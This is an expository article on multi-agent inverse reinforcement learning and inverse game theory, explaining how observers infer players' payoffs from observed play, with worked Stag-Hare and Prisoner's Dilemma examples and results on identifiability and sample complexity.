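# Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning and inverse game theory

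## The inverse problem and the game theory it needs

Game theorists usually start with what each player wants and work out how they will play. In inverse game theory, an observer sees how several agents acted together and tries to infer what each of them wanted. Machine-learning researchers call much the same task multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, mostly when the agents act over many steps in an environment that changes as they act.

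Two drivers reach a junction at the same moment from crossing roads, and each can go or wait. A camera records thousands of such meetings, so an observer knows how often both drivers waited, how often one went first, and how often both went and had to brake. The observer wants to know how much each driver minded losing five seconds and how much risk of a collision they would accept to save them, but the camera does not record this. It is hard to infer from the recordings because a driver who went first may have been in a hurry or may have expected the other to stop. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) addresses a real version of this problem by inferring drivers' preferences from recordings of cut-ins, where one car moves into the lane just ahead of another.

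### What the observer has and what is missing

The observer starts with the players, the actions open to each of them, the rules that turn actions into outcomes, and a record of play. The missing piece is each player's payoff, the number that player tries to make large. (Economists say utility. In games over many steps the usual word is reward, and control engineers flip the sign and speak of cost.)

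A joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ specifies one action for every player, and $u_i(a)$ is player $i$'s payoff when the players choose $a$. The forward problem is to predict play from the payoffs $u_i$, and the inverse problem is to find payoffs $u_1, \dots, u_n$ that would make the given play an equilibrium, meaning roughly that no player would gain by acting differently.

Versions of the problem differ in how much the observer knows. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, imagine drivers who choose routes over the same road network every day, with some roads closed on some days. The observer knows the network and each day's pattern of play, and must find one set of payoffs that accounts for all the days. If no such payoffs exist, the observer must report that, and an experimenter can conclude that the model of behaviour is wrong. The paper also poses a harder version,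 in which the observer does not know which players affect which. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, give the observer only a sample of action pairs from two players, without the probabilities behind them. They also ask for every payoff function that fits, because there is always more than one. For example, if every outcome is worth zero to everybody, any behaviour is an equilibrium.

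In practice, observers usually infer weights on the measurable consequences of a joint action rather than a separate payoff for each joint action. In an example from *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013), a driver's choice of route has measurable consequences, such as travel time, distance and the number of intersections, and only the weights on them are hidden. The payoff is then $u_i(a) = w \cdot \phi_i(a)$, where $\phi_i(a)$ lists the measurements and $w$ holds the unknown weights. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) estimates how people combine several objectives into one payoff.

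Payoffs help explain behavior and predict it, particularly in situations that haven't occurred, such as how these drivers would behave if the city put in a roundabout. A table of past choices cannot show this, since nobody has yet chosen anything at the roundabout, but payoffs might if they stay the same when the rules change. People who design rules for auctions or toll roads need the same information. Barbara and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers mostly infer rewards as a first step toward training new policies.

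### Why inverting one agent at a time fails

The single-agent problem is older and better understood. It concerns one agent in a Markov decision process, an environment that moves between states with probabilities that depend on the agent's actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions would make the agent's observed behaviour optimal, described the full set, and gave three algorithms for choosing from it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to learn tasks from an expert. Driving was one of their motivating cases, because it is hard to specify how a good driver balances competing aims. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features and looked for behaviour that matched the expert's. Both approaches rely on the assumption that the agent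 acts optimally, which makes its behaviour evidence about its reward function.

This logic fails with a second agent. In the Stag-Hare game, for example, two players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2: Stag | Player 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Hare** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

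Suppose an observer watches a hundred rounds and both players choose Hare every time. If the observer applies single-agent inversion to player 1, treating player 2 as part of the environment, they will infer that player 1 gets more from Hare than from Stag. That holds only while player 2 keeps choosing Hare. With a partner who chooses Stag, player 1 gets 3 from Stag and nothing from Hare.

If the observer treats the pair as one agent with one goal, the record looks like a hundred mistakes in a row, because a single planner would never settle for 1 each when 3 each was available. But neither player is making a mistake. Each is doing as well as it can given what the other does, which is different from reaching an optimum. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) points out that all optimal policies of a single agent are worth the same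 to it, whereas two equilibria of one game can be worth quite different amounts. The observer therefore needs a replacement for "optimal", and game theory has several.

### Best responses and regret

A one-shot game consists of the players, a set of actions $A_i$ for each player $i$, and each player's payoff $u_i(a)$ from the joint action $a$. A strategy $\sigma_i$ is a probability distribution over player $i$'s actions. It is pure if it puts all its weight on one action and mixed otherwise. We write $\sigma_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$, and $u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$ for player $i$'s average payoff. A best response is a strategy that maximizes this average while the others' strategies stay fixed.

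In the Stag-Hare game, if the other player chooses Stag with probability $p$, then Stag is worth $3p$ and Hare is worth $1-p$. Stag is better when $p$ is above 1/4, Hare is better when $p$ is below 1/4, and the two are equally good when $p$ is exactly 1/4.

Regret measures how far a player is from a best response. Fix some change $f$ in how player $i$ acts and ask what the change would have gained, averaged over the joint play $\sigma$:

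$$r_f(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\left[\,u_i(f(a_i), a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\,\right].$$

The answer depends on which deviations are allowed. Waugh and colleagues distinguish a fixed deviation ("always play Hare") from a switch deviation ("whenever I would have played Stag, play Hare instead"). They call joint play an ε-equilibrium if no allowed deviation would gain any player more than ε. When players choose independently, the Nash gap is the largest gain any one of them could make by deviating alone. If both players of the Stag-Hare game choose by tossing a fair coin, each earns 1 on average and could earn 1.5 by always choosing Stag, so the Nash gap is 0.5.

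### Four kinds of equilibrium

**Nash equilibrium.** The players choose independently, and each strategy is a best response to the others:

$$u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \ge u_i(a_i', \sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i'.$$

Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. The Stag-Hare game has three: both players choose Stag, both choose Hare, or each chooses Stag with probability 1/4. Each player's expected payoff is 3, 1 and 3/4, respectively. Nash noted that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and that this need not hold in other games.

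**Correlated equilibrium.** Here the players' choices may depend on a shared signal. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, trace the idea to Robert Aumann's work of 1974 and describe it by way of a mediator. The mediator draws a joint action from a distribution $q$ and tells each player, in private, only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying:

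$$\sum_{a_{-i}} q(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i,\ a_i,\ a_i'.$$

A traffic light does this job at a junction. In the Stag-Hare game, the inequalities require each of the two mismatched outcomes to be at most three times as likely as both players choosing Stag, and at most a third as likely as both choosing Hare. A public coin toss that sends both players to Stag on heads and both to Hare on tails easily satisfies these inequalities and gives each player an average payoff of 2.

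Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but the converse is false, and a mediator can sometimes help players get higher payoffs than they could by acting independently. In an example from Aumann that Forges and Ray retell, the best Nash equilibrium gives each player 14/3, while a correlated equilibrium gives each player 5.

**Quantal response equilibrium (QRE).** Real players slip. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, let each player choose better actions more often, though not always, and let everyone expect the same of everyone else. In the most common form, the logit form, the probabilities solve

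$$\sigma_i(a_i) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, u_i(a_i, \sigma_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp\big(\beta\, u_i(a_i', \sigma_{-i})\big)},$$

where the precision β sets how sharply choices respond to differences in payoff. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the result as a smoothed version of the sharp best responses of standard theory. At β = 0 the players of the Stag-Hare game choose at random. At β = 1 the equation has one solution, in which each chooses Stag about 94% of the time. At β = 5 it has three, with Stag at about 1%, 17% and almost 100%, and as β grows further these approach the three Nash equilibria. The solution that starts from coin-tossing at β = 0 and changes continuously as β rises ends with both players at Stag. This is an instance of McKelvey and Palfrey's result that the logit model picks out a single Nash equilibrium in almost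 every game.

**Stackelberg equilibrium.** One player, the leader, commits to a strategy $x$ that the other can see, and the follower then plays a best response $b(x)$. The leader looks ahead and picks

$$x^* \in \arg\max_x\, u_L(x, b(x)), \qquad b(x) \in \arg\max_y\, u_F(x, y),$$

where $u_L$ and $u_F$ are the two payoffs. In the Stag-Hare game the leader commits to Stag, the follower joins in, and both get 3. The other two Nash equilibria vanish. The standard applications are in security, where a guard's patrol schedule is the commitment and an attacker responds to it.

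An observer has to choose one of these concepts before inferring anything, and the choice can determine whether any payoffs fit the data. Suppose both players choose Stag in half the rounds and both choose Hare in the other half. No payoffs make this pattern a Nash equilibrium, because players who each mix half and half independently would choose different actions half the time. The pattern is, however, a correlated equilibrium under the Stag-Hare payoffs.

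Or suppose each player independently chooses Stag 94% of the time. With QRE at β = 1, the payoffs of 3 and 1 explain this. An observer who assumes exact Nash play must instead conclude that the players are indifferent between the two actions. If mismatches have a payoff of zero, then either meeting at Hare is worth about sixteen times as much as meeting at Stag, which reverses the preference inferred under QRE, or both are worthless.

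### Play over many steps

Drivers do not meet once and vanish, and most of the settings that interest roboticists unfold over time. The model for these is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit it to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley and call it the first general dynamic model of a game. At each step play is in some state $s$, the players choose a joint action $a$, each player $i$ collects a reward $R^i(s, a)$, and the next state follows with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A strategy, here usually called a policy, gives a distribution over actions for every state. Its worth to player $i$ from state $s$ is

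$$V^i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^i(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its own $V^i$, from any state, by changing its policy alone. The Nash gap carries over with value in place of payoff, and Freihaut and Ramponi propose it as the yardstick for a policy that an observer recovers from data.

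Repeating the Stag-Hare game forever gives a Markov game with a single state. It is still an equilibrium for both players to choose Stag every time, or for both to choose Hare every time. With γ = 0.9, these equilibria are worth 30 and 10 to each player, respectively. Inference gets harder with more states because an observed action reflects future rewards as well as present ones. If stags grow scarce after a few hunts, a player who turns to Hare today may dislike Stag, doubt the other player, or be letting the herd recover.

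### Where the problem came from

The earliest precursor of inverse game theory is revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson and later Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian developed from the 1940s to the 1980s. It is a way to test whether any utility function could explain what a shopper buys as prices change. Each purchase adds inequalities that the utilities must satisfy, so the set of candidates shrinks as more purchases are observed. The shopper has no opponent, but Kuleshov and Schrijvers adopted the same approach for games, describing the answer as the set of utilities that satisfy such inequalities.

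Econometricians extended the inverse problem to agents who respond to one another. Around 1990 Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, among others, began to treat entry into a market as a game. Whether a firm opens in a town depends on which rivals do, so where firms open is evidence about profits. In 1995 Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes estimated both what car buyers valued and what cars cost to make by assuming that manufacturers' prices were in equilibrium. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), introduced the same year, gave experimenters a statistical model of games in which people make mistakes.

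Machine learning researchers took up the problem later. Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it with four traffic signals, each managed by its own agent, and a central controller that learns the agents' rewards and coordinates them. They warned that learning each reward separately can fail, because what is optimal for one agent may be bad for another. They still learned the rewards separately in their experiment, because the four signals together have about 40 million states. The agents also shared a common goal, so the work did not address the competitive case, where equilibrium concepts matter most. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell addressed that case in 2011, calling it the inverse equilibrium problem. In their approach, regret plays the role that optimality plays for a single agent. They later tested their method on data about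 hotel chains entering markets in Texas.

Much of the work since then has assumed that the observed play is already an equilibrium. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) instead assumes that the agents are still learning and that the observer can pay them, which lets the observer change the game to find out what they want.

### Two neighbouring problems

Imitation learning also starts from a record of behaviour, but its goal is a policy that behaves the same way, which it can learn without identifying the payoffs. Suppose both players have always chosen Stag, and a fee of 4 is then introduced for choosing it. A pure imitator still predicts Stag. An observer who knows the payoffs sees that Stag can now earn at most −1 and predicts Hare. The two approaches overlap, however. In *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) built their imitation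 method for Markov games on a generalised form of inverse reinforcement learning, and they faced one of the same problems, that a game can have several equilibria.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is less closely related to inverse game theory than its name suggests. In the 2016 paper of that name, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan describe a game in which a human and a robot share one payoff, which only the human knows at the start. The robot learns the payoff while helping to pursue it, and the human may act partly to teach, for instance by taking a less direct route that makes the goal obvious. In inverse game theory, the observer is usually outside the game, and the players have different, sometimes opposing, goals and no particular reason to make them easy to infer.

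## What observed play can reveal about payoffs

An observer who watched the same players forever would know exactly how often they chose each joint action, but would still not know their payoffs. Econometricians call this a problem of identification. Unlimited data point-identify the payoffs if only one payoff function fits, and partially identify them if several do. In games, payoffs are nearly always only partially identified. The feasible payoff set contains every payoff function under which the observed play is an equilibrium, and an observer can rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

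### Three changes to payoffs that do not change play

Rescaling is the mildest ambiguity. Doubling all of player 1's payoffs also doubles everything it could gain or lose by acting differently, so every equilibrium remains an equilibrium. Adding a constant has no effect either. Each player has its own scale, so an observer who sees both players choose Stag cannot tell which of them wants it more. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) relates payoffs to how often players make mistakes, but its formula depends only on the product of the precision β and the payoffs. An observer who does not know β therefore cannot distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake.

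A bigger gap is that equilibrium play does not restrict the payoffs a player could not have reached by changing only its own action. If both players of the Stag-Hare game always choose Stag, the equilibrium condition for player 1 involves only its payoffs from Stag and from Hare against a partner who chooses Stag. Its other two payoffs, against a partner who chooses Hare, could be anything. In a two-player game with ten actions each, one pure equilibrium restricts 10 of a player's 100 payoffs, or 10 of 1,000 if a third player also has ten actions.

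Least obvious is a term in a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do:

$$u_i'(a) = u_i(a) + k_i(a_{-i}).$$

When players choose simultaneously, player $i$ cannot affect $a_{-i}$, so $k_i$ drops out of every difference $u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$. The conditions for Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and QRE depend on payoffs only through these differences, so no amount of data on one-shot play can reveal $k_i$, even if $k_i$ is large.

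The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this matters. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. We then subtract 4 from a player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates. Each cell gives the player's own payoff before and after the change.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
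|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 → −1 | 0 → 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

In both the original and the altered game, defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The incentives are the same, so players should defect in both. In the original game this leaves them worse off, because mutual cooperation would give them 3 each instead of 1. In the altered game mutual cooperation would give them −1 each, and mutual defection is the best outcome for both.

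Suppose a regulator introduces a fine of 3 for defecting. An observer using either version of the game would correctly predict that the players will switch to cooperating. In the original game, the fine raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3, but in the altered game it lowers each payoff from 1 to −1. The observer can therefore predict how the players will respond to the fine without knowing whether it helps or harms them.

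Some settings limit this term. In a zero-sum game, anything added to player 1's payoff is subtracted from player 2's, which changes player 2's incentives. A Stackelberg leader influences what the follower does, so a term in the follower's action affects the leader's choice. In a repeated game, two players may each cooperate for as long as the other has always done so. This is an equilibrium of the original game if the discount factor is at least 1/2, but it is never an equilibrium of the altered game, because there the punishment (mutual defection) is better for both players than mutual cooperation. An observer who saw such conditional cooperation could therefore rule out the altered payoffs.

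### One equilibrium, many games

Freihaut and Ramponi describe the feasible set explicitly for a Markov game in which the players follow a pure Nash equilibrium. Every reward function that fits has the form

$$R^i(s,a) = V^i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^i(s') - L^i(s,a).$$

Here $V^i(s)$ is what state $s$ is worth to player $i$ in equilibrium, and $L^i(s,a)$ is what the player would lose if the players chose $a$ once and then returned to the equilibrium. The loss is zero for the equilibrium joint action. It must be zero or more if player $i$ alone departs from that action, and it can be any number, positive or negative, if anyone else departs. The observer can pick any values and any losses that meet these conditions, and the formula returns a reward function that fits. (The lemma in the February 2025 version of the paper sets the loss to zero when others depart, but the paper's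 own Stag-Hare example leaves those rewards free, which is right.)

In a one-shot game, the formula reduces to the inequalities already described. An observer who sees both players choose Stag can conclude only that each player gets at least as much from Stag as from Hare when the other chooses Stag. The paper gives two games that meet this condition, shown below as A and B next to the running example.

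| Player 1, player 2 | True game | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| **Pure equilibria** | both Stag; both Hare | both Stag | both Stag; either mismatch |

In game A, Stag is better whatever the other player does, so the coordination problem disappears. An observer who settled on A would never expect the players to get stuck at Hare. Game B is close to a game of chicken, where the players want to avoid both choosing Hare. An observer who used B to advise the players might recommend its equilibrium in which player 1 chooses Hare and player 2 chooses Stag. In the true game, both players would then get nothing, and player 1 could gain 3 by switching to Stag.

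In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues observed that rewards learned naively from play tend to lack the strategic structure of the original game. The final version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper shows how large the resulting error can be. For any method that picks a non-constant reward function from the set that fits one observed equilibrium, there is a Markov game in which some equilibrium of the recovered game has a Nash gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the true game, the largest order possible with bounded rewards. The proof uses a Stag-Hare game in which the players' first joint action sends them to one of three states, where they then stay. This is a worst case, and a method with good additional information may do much better, but a perfect estimate of the observed policy does not prevent it.

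The paper's first remedy is to require the rewards to fit every equilibrium of the true game, not only the one played. This would help a lot in the Stag-Hare game, because the mixed equilibrium, in which Stag has probability 1/4, implies that the payoff difference between Stag and Hare is three times as large against a Stag player as against a Hare player. But an observer rarely sees equilibria that nobody played, and the paper notes that computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general.

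### What noisy play adds

Players who slip reveal more, because they sometimes put each other in situations that exact players would never reach. Write $d_S$ for what a player gains by choosing Stag instead of Hare against a partner who chooses Stag, and $d_H$ for what it gains by choosing Hare instead of Stag against a partner who chooses Hare. In the true game these are 3 and 1. Let player 1 choose Stag with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. Taking logarithms in the logit formula for player 1 gives

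$$\frac{1}{\beta_1}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = q\,d_S - (1-q)\,d_H,$$

and player 2's equation swaps the roles of $p$ and $q$ and uses $\beta_2$.

Freihaut and Ramponi work an example in which the two players have the same payoffs but precisions of 0.5 and 1. They choose Stag about 78% and 89% of the time. Putting these numbers in gives

$$0.89\,d_S - 0.11\,d_H = 2.53, \qquad 0.78\,d_S - 0.22\,d_H = 2.09,$$

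with the solution $d_S \approx 2.97$ and $d_H \approx 1.03$. The true values are 3 and 1, and rounding in the frequencies accounts for the difference. (The paper prints the first difference with the wrong sign, and its λ is a precision here but the inverse of one elsewhere.) Both of the misleading games in the table are now out. Game A has $d_S = 2$ and $d_H = -1$, and game B has 0 and −9.

However, the observer has recovered only two payoff differences, not the four payoffs themselves. Subtracting 3 from a player's payoff whenever the partner chooses Stag makes meeting at Stag worth 0 and leaves meeting at Hare worth 1, but the players behave exactly as before. So the observer still does not know which meeting the players prefer.

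The example also works only because the two players happen to have the same payoffs but different precisions. If their precisions were also the same, their equations would coincide. At β = 1 each chooses Stag about 94% of the time, and the single equation is roughly $0.94\,d_S - 0.06\,d_H = 2.76$. The true values satisfy it, but so do $d_S = 3.6$ with $d_H = 10$, and $d_S = 2.6$ with $d_H = -5$, which makes Stag the better choice against any partner. The players rarely face a partner who chooses Hare, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do against one. If the players had different payoffs, the observer would have only one equation for each player's two payoff differences.

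A small measurement error can greatly distort the estimates even when the two equations differ. In the example, player 1's unrounded rate of choosing Stag is 78.4%. Suppose the observer measures 80%, an ordinary sampling error over six or seven hundred rounds, and gets everything else right. The estimates become about $d_S = 3.5$ and $d_H = 3.3$, so $d_H$ is more than three times its true value.

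In experiments on simple games, Freihaut and Ramponi compared rewards recovered from noisy play with rewards recovered from Nash play. With noisy play, the recovered games had no new pure equilibria, and the recovered rewards correlated significantly better with the true ones. They attribute these results to noisy players trying every action and having a unique equilibrium, although the Stag-Hare game has three equilibria under noisy play at β = 5.

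### Why only averages come back

The limit in the Stag-Hare example is general. A player who chooses at the same time as the others responds to what an action is worth on average, given how the others play. In a one-shot game,

$$\frac{1}{\beta_i}\log\frac{\sigma_i(a_i)}{\sigma_i(a_i')} = \sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma_{-i}(a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big].$$

The left side is observable if the precision is known. The right side is a difference between two averages, and many payoff tables have the same averages. If two players have ten actions each, there are nine independent equations for each player's 100 payoffs. If the observer knows that the game is zero-sum, there are 18 equations for one shared table of 100 payoffs, which is still far too few to determine the payoffs.

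This would do little harm if the other players never changed how they play, but observers usually want payoffs to predict what happens when someone does. Suppose player 1 always tosses a coin to choose between Stag and Hare, and player 2, with precision 1, responds by choosing Stag 73% of the time. The payoffs $d_S = 3$, $d_H = 1$ fit this behavior, but so do $d_S = -1$, $d_H = -3$, which describe a player who would rather not match. If player 1 now commits to Stag, player 2 would choose Stag 95% of the time under the first payoffs and only 27% under the second. The observer could not determine which payoffs player 2 has by watching more rounds in which player 1 tosses a coin.

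*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves an impossibility result for a leader who must choose a strategy using the follower's recovered payoffs. It constructs a game where, if the observer sees the follower respond to only one fixed leader strategy, no method can guarantee a loss below a certain constant with probability above one half. The constant does not shrink with more observations. A leader who can vary its strategy can avoid this limit.

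Assuming that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time or risk, reduces the number of unknowns, but not always enough to determine the weights. Bergerault and colleagues point out that a follower with $m$ actions supplies $m-1$ equations, so a single leader strategy can determine at most $m-1$ weights, and may determine fewer if the features vary together. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) returns a set of rewards for a zero-sum game, rather than one estimate, when a comparable rank condition fails.

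Another useful assumption is that rewards are separable, meaning that a player's reward is one term for its own action plus one for the other player's:

$$R(s,a,b) = R_A(s,a) + R_B(s,b).$$

In a one-shot game, the opponent's play now adds the same constant to the expected payoff of each of a player's actions. If the player's precision is known, an analyst can therefore recover $R_A$ up to a constant from that player's choices, however the opponent behaves. Freihaut and Ramponi work out the zero-sum case, where the analyst can recover $R_B$ from the other player's choices in the same way and so knows the whole reward function up to additive constants.

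Separability is a strong assumption, though, because it means that a player's best action in a one-shot game never depends on what the other does. This removes most of what makes the Stag-Hare game interesting. Outside zero-sum games, an observer also still can't recover $R_B$, since a player's own behaviour doesn't reveal it. For example, lowering the temptation payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 5 to 4 makes the game separable, so that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3. An observer can recover the loss of 1 from noisy play, but not the gain of 3, because it doesn't affect anyone's choices.

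### Rare actions and limited records

Real observers have only finite records of play, which causes a separate problem if they assume an exact equilibrium. Suppose player 2 always chooses Stag. If player 1 also always chooses Stag, its payoff from Stag must be at least its payoff from Hare. If player 1 instead chooses Hare once in a thousand rounds, the two payoffs must be equal, because in a Nash equilibrium a player randomises only between actions that are equally good. That single observation of Hare shrinks the set of feasible payoff pairs from a region to a line.

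Barbara and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the feasible set can be impossible to learn. They measure the error between two sets by the largest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other. Payoffs of 1 for Stag and −1 for Hare belong to the first set and lie at distance 1 from everything in the second. As Hare becomes rarer, this distance stays the same, but the two cases become harder to tell apart. An action with probability 1/1,000, for example, has a 37% chance of never appearing in a thousand rounds. So no finite number of rounds is enough for every possible pair of strategies.

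The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has probability at least $\pi_{\min}$. Let $n$ be the number of actions per player, ε the error the observer will accept, and δ the chance of exceeding it. In the worst case any method then needs a number of rounds of order at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)} + \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

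The first part is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use at all, and the second is the number needed to measure how often they use them. With ten actions, a minimum probability of 1%, an error of 0.1 and a 5% risk, the two parts come to about 300 and 1,300 observations, leaving out constant factors. A simple procedure achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. It counts how often each player chose each action, then uses linear inequalities to describe the set of all payoff functions that make those frequencies an equilibrium.

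Real players may not play an exact equilibrium, and allowing for small errors also removes the jump. If the observer assumes only that no player could gain more than α by deviating, the payoffs can differ even when a player sometimes chooses Hare. A player who chooses Hare with probability π would gain π times the payoff difference by giving it up, so the difference can be as large as α/π. Payoffs between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so once π is below α/2, occasional choices of Hare no longer force the two payoffs to be close.

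This tolerance is expensive when it is small. Barbara and colleagues prove that the number of rounds must then be of order at least

$$\frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,\alpha},$$

and that the same counting procedure achieves this when ε is small. With α = 0.01, the 1,300 rounds of the earlier calculation become 130,000. The expense comes from actions whose probability is close to α/2, where a rare action begins to restrict the payoffs. To place the boundary of the feasible set correctly, the observer has to measure a small probability with a small relative error, and that takes a long record.

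An observer can make estimation easier by choosing a looser α, which allows a larger set of payoffs. If the players are in exact equilibrium, this set still contains the true payoffs, but it narrows them down less. All of these results assume that both players keep to fixed strategies and randomise independently, which would not hold for players who are still learning the game.

### Watching several similar games

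A longer record of the same equilibrium improves the estimate of the feasible set but does not shrink the true set. Shrinking it requires variation in the setting, which analysts often have. For example, they can see the same kind of firms compete in many towns, or the same drivers use a road network on days with different roadworks.

*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) models one underlying two-player game and several slightly different versions of it, with a correlated equilibrium observed in each. It assumes only that the differences between versions are no larger than some known size, whereas econometric work usually assumes a probability distribution for them. It makes no assumption about which equilibrium the players select. The games that fit the observations form a convex set. The observer can compute the set's diameter, which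 is the largest difference in any single payoff between two games that both fit, by solving a manageable number of convex programs, such as 200 linear programs for a game with ten actions per player. If the diameter is large, the observer knows before trying that no estimation method can recover the payoffs from those data.

Variation in play alone is not enough to identify payoffs, because a game in which no player's payoff depends on the outcome fits every observation. Known changes to the incentives can rule out such a game. Suppose the authorities charge each player a fee of 2 for choosing Stag and both still choose it. Each player must then gain at least 2 from choosing Stag against a Stag player, measured in the same money as the fee, which also settles the scale. A change in behaviour can be harder to interpret. If the fee rises to 4 and both players move to Hare, the observer cannot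 conclude that the fee exceeded the gain, because both choosing Hare was already an equilibrium and the players may have just switched to it.

Neither fees nor variety can reveal a term that depends only on the other player's action. To recover that, the observer needs some direct information about payoffs. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* considers an observer who also sees each player's average payoff in each version, as when an analyst knows two firms' quarterly revenues or how long drivers spent in traffic. Arrange the observed equilibria as the rows of a matrix $E$, with one column for each joint action. If there are as many linearly independent equilibria as joint actions, the recovered payoffs $\hat{u}_i$ satisfy

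$$\max_a |u_i(a) - \hat{u}_i(a)| \le 2\,\|E^{-1}\|_\infty\,\eta.$$

The norm of $E^{-1}$ is small when the observed equilibria differ a lot from one another. If the players settle on a different joint action in each version of the game, and every joint action is covered, the observer can read each payoff almost directly, with an error of at most 2η. Suppose instead that a game has four joint actions, and each of four observed equilibria puts 26% probability on a different one and spreads the rest evenly over the other three. These equilibria are linearly independent but nearly the same, and the bound on the error rises to about 220η. The paper shows with an example of this type that the bound is essentially tight, so even a large number of observations can leave a large error if the equilibria are too similar.

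An observer can also learn more about an agent's rewards by watching it with different partners. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies agents whose choices reflect both their own rewards and some concern for the rewards of others. Watching one agent in two groups can narrow its feasible rewards to a single function plus an unknown constant for each state. This assumes that the observer already knows how altruistic the agent is, and that the environment responds differently to the agent's actions in each group because the other members differ. Even then, some ambiguity can remain unless the agent is purely selfish, because its behaviour also depends on the others' rewards, which the observer must infer too.

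## Recovering payoffs from correlated play

If players' actions are correlated, as drivers' are at a traffic light, an observer can look for payoffs that make the observed play a correlated equilibrium. The inverse problem is then computationally easy to solve, because each condition on the payoffs is a linear inequality.

### When the assumption suits the data

A signal that all the players respond to is the obvious case of correlated play, but people don't follow every signal. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) privately recommended actions to subjects playing Chicken, a game in which each player yields or dares and both do badly if both dare. Subjects typically followed the recommendations only if these came from a correlated equilibrium that paid better than the available Nash equilibria. In one treatment, 80% of the time, both players were advised to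 yield. Following the advice would have earned each player 6.8 on average, more than any symmetric correlated equilibrium, but a player who expects the other to yield does better by daring, so the advice was not a correlated equilibrium. Another treatment used a correlated equilibrium that paid each player only 4.8, less than the 5.4 from independent randomising. Subjects followed the advice less often in both treatments.

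Correlation can also arise without a signal, among players who learn from a shared history. *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal et al., 2022) describes a learning rule by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. After each round, a player calculates how much more it would have earned by playing another action every time it played its current one. It switches to that action with a probability proportional to the gain, and otherwise repeats its current action. If every player does this, the long-run frequencies of joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria. Econometricians have made a related assumption about bidders in online ad auctions.

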